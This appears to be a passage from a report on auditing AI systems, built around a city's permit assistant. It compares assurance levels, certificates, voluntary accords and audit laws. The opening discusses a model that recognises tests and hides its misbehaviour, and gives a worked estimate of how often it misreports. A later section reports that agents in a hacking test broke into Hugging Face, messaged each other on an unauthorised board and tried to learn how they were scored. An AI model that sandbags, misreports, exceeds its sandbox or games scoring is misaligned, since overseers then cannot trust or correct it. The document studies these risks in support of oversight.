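Auditors at AAL-1 can read the model's chain of thought and count how often it mentions being tested, as Apollo did with Astra, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If it held back in every test it recognised, the auditors would find no evidence of a problem, just as they would with a harmless model.

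At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to use access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging. Auditors could, for example, strengthen or weaken the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This could show that recognising a test affects behaviour in the situations they tried, but it wouldn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Auditors would also confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined.

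Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would help most, because it covers real work. Suppose auditors find false reports in 0.2% of test runs and 1% of comparable customer tasks. If recognising a test always prevents misreporting, the model must have recognised about 80% of the tests, since only the other 20% would show the true rate. Auditors could then estimate that share without relying on the model's written reasoning. They would still need to spot false reports in customers' work, which is hard without an independent log to compare them with.

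AAL-4 adds strong evidence that the company has no hidden models and has not altered its records. That evidence concerns the company's honesty, but a model can learn to misreport even in training that the company fully disclosed. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 leaves uncertainty about unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. For a city, a high assurance level is therefore strong evidence about the developer but weaker evidence about the assistant's records.

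### A proposal to certify results

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for a certificate that depends on what a system achieves in use. They distinguish *responsible* AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from *trustworthy* AI, which concerns results that outsiders can verify. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers internal processes. They reviewed existing AI governance schemes and found none that combined a minimum standard of governance, independent evidence of good results, and a signal that buyers could recognise.

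The economic argument for certificates and audits starts from Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell careful companies from the rest. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that documents its product's weaknesses gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and a company that stays silent avoids this risk. A survey of 56 venture capital practitioners supports part of the argument. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

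For the permit assistant, such a certificate might require evidence that cities using it approve fewer dangerous buildings, or answer residents faster without making more mistakes. This evidence would be far more useful to a buyer than evidence of a well-kept risk register. It would also take longer to collect, because dangerous buildings are rare and may go undiscovered for years. A city that buys an assistant often changes its procedures at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Results from other cities may not carry over to the buyer's city, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

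A certificate can separate good vendors from bad ones only if bad vendors find it hard to get. Whatever a new scheme measures, it will need rules for who picks and pays the examiner, or vendors will look for the most lenient one.

### Audits in practice and in law

Outside examination of the leading developers is still mostly voluntary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR published its own investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

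Few outsiders have been able to describe the behaviour of a company's agents in such detail. But METR was investigating an incident that Hugging Face had already disclosed, whereas auditors are supposed to find problems before somebody else is harmed. METR also had at most about five weeks, since OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for longer, could examine more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported in September that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators will add less if they need the company's permission to choose what they examine or to publish findings it dislikes, because they would then be closer to consultants than to auditors.

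On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

SB 53, the California law on the most capable models, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. AB 1405, a California bill, proposed in 2025 that AI auditors enrol in a state register and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. A city could then look up an auditor as easily as it looks up a builder's licence. But an entry alone would not show that the auditor does good work, just as it doesn't for a newly enrolled accounting firm.

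Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated tools to help choose staff to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. The law applies only if the tool has a substantial influence on the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer broke the law, used no such tool, or had decided its tool didn't count. A city that requires audits in its contracts can avoid this ambiguity by naming the product and the date, and by giving the vendor no say in whether the requirement applies.

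### Cost and out-of-date findings

Every audit covers a past period, and AI products change quickly. If the vendor replaces the assistant's model the day after one of AIUC's quarterly tests, the city could process about 2,500 applications before the next test. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate might remain formally valid for much longer. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse automatically when a condition fails. They would combine thorough reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring of the rest.

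The city can write a simple version of this into its contract by requiring the vendor to announce any new reservation by an auditor and any lapse of a certificate, as it already must announce updates. Until somebody has tested a new version of the system, officials read every file. The arrangement depends on the vendor's honesty, so the city still needs its weekly sample.

The proposed safeguards for independence would raise the price of audits. They include disclosing all financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and, at AAL-3, payment from a source other than the audited company. A developer with billions in revenue can afford to spend several million dollars a year on audits. A small vendor that sells a $200,000 assistant can't pay $300,000 for an AAL-1 audit unless it spreads the cost over many customers, so requiring the audit would favour large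 suppliers. Brundage and colleagues accept that lower levels suit lower risks.

The city's own trial costs $7,500, a fortieth of the lowest estimate for AAL-1. Two officials each spend half an hour on 150 defective applications, for a total of 150 hours at $50 an hour. The trial measures how the assistant handles this city's files, which few auditors will examine. Auditors are worth their higher price for matters that no customer can observe, such as what the developer rewarded in training and whether the developer hid a known fault.
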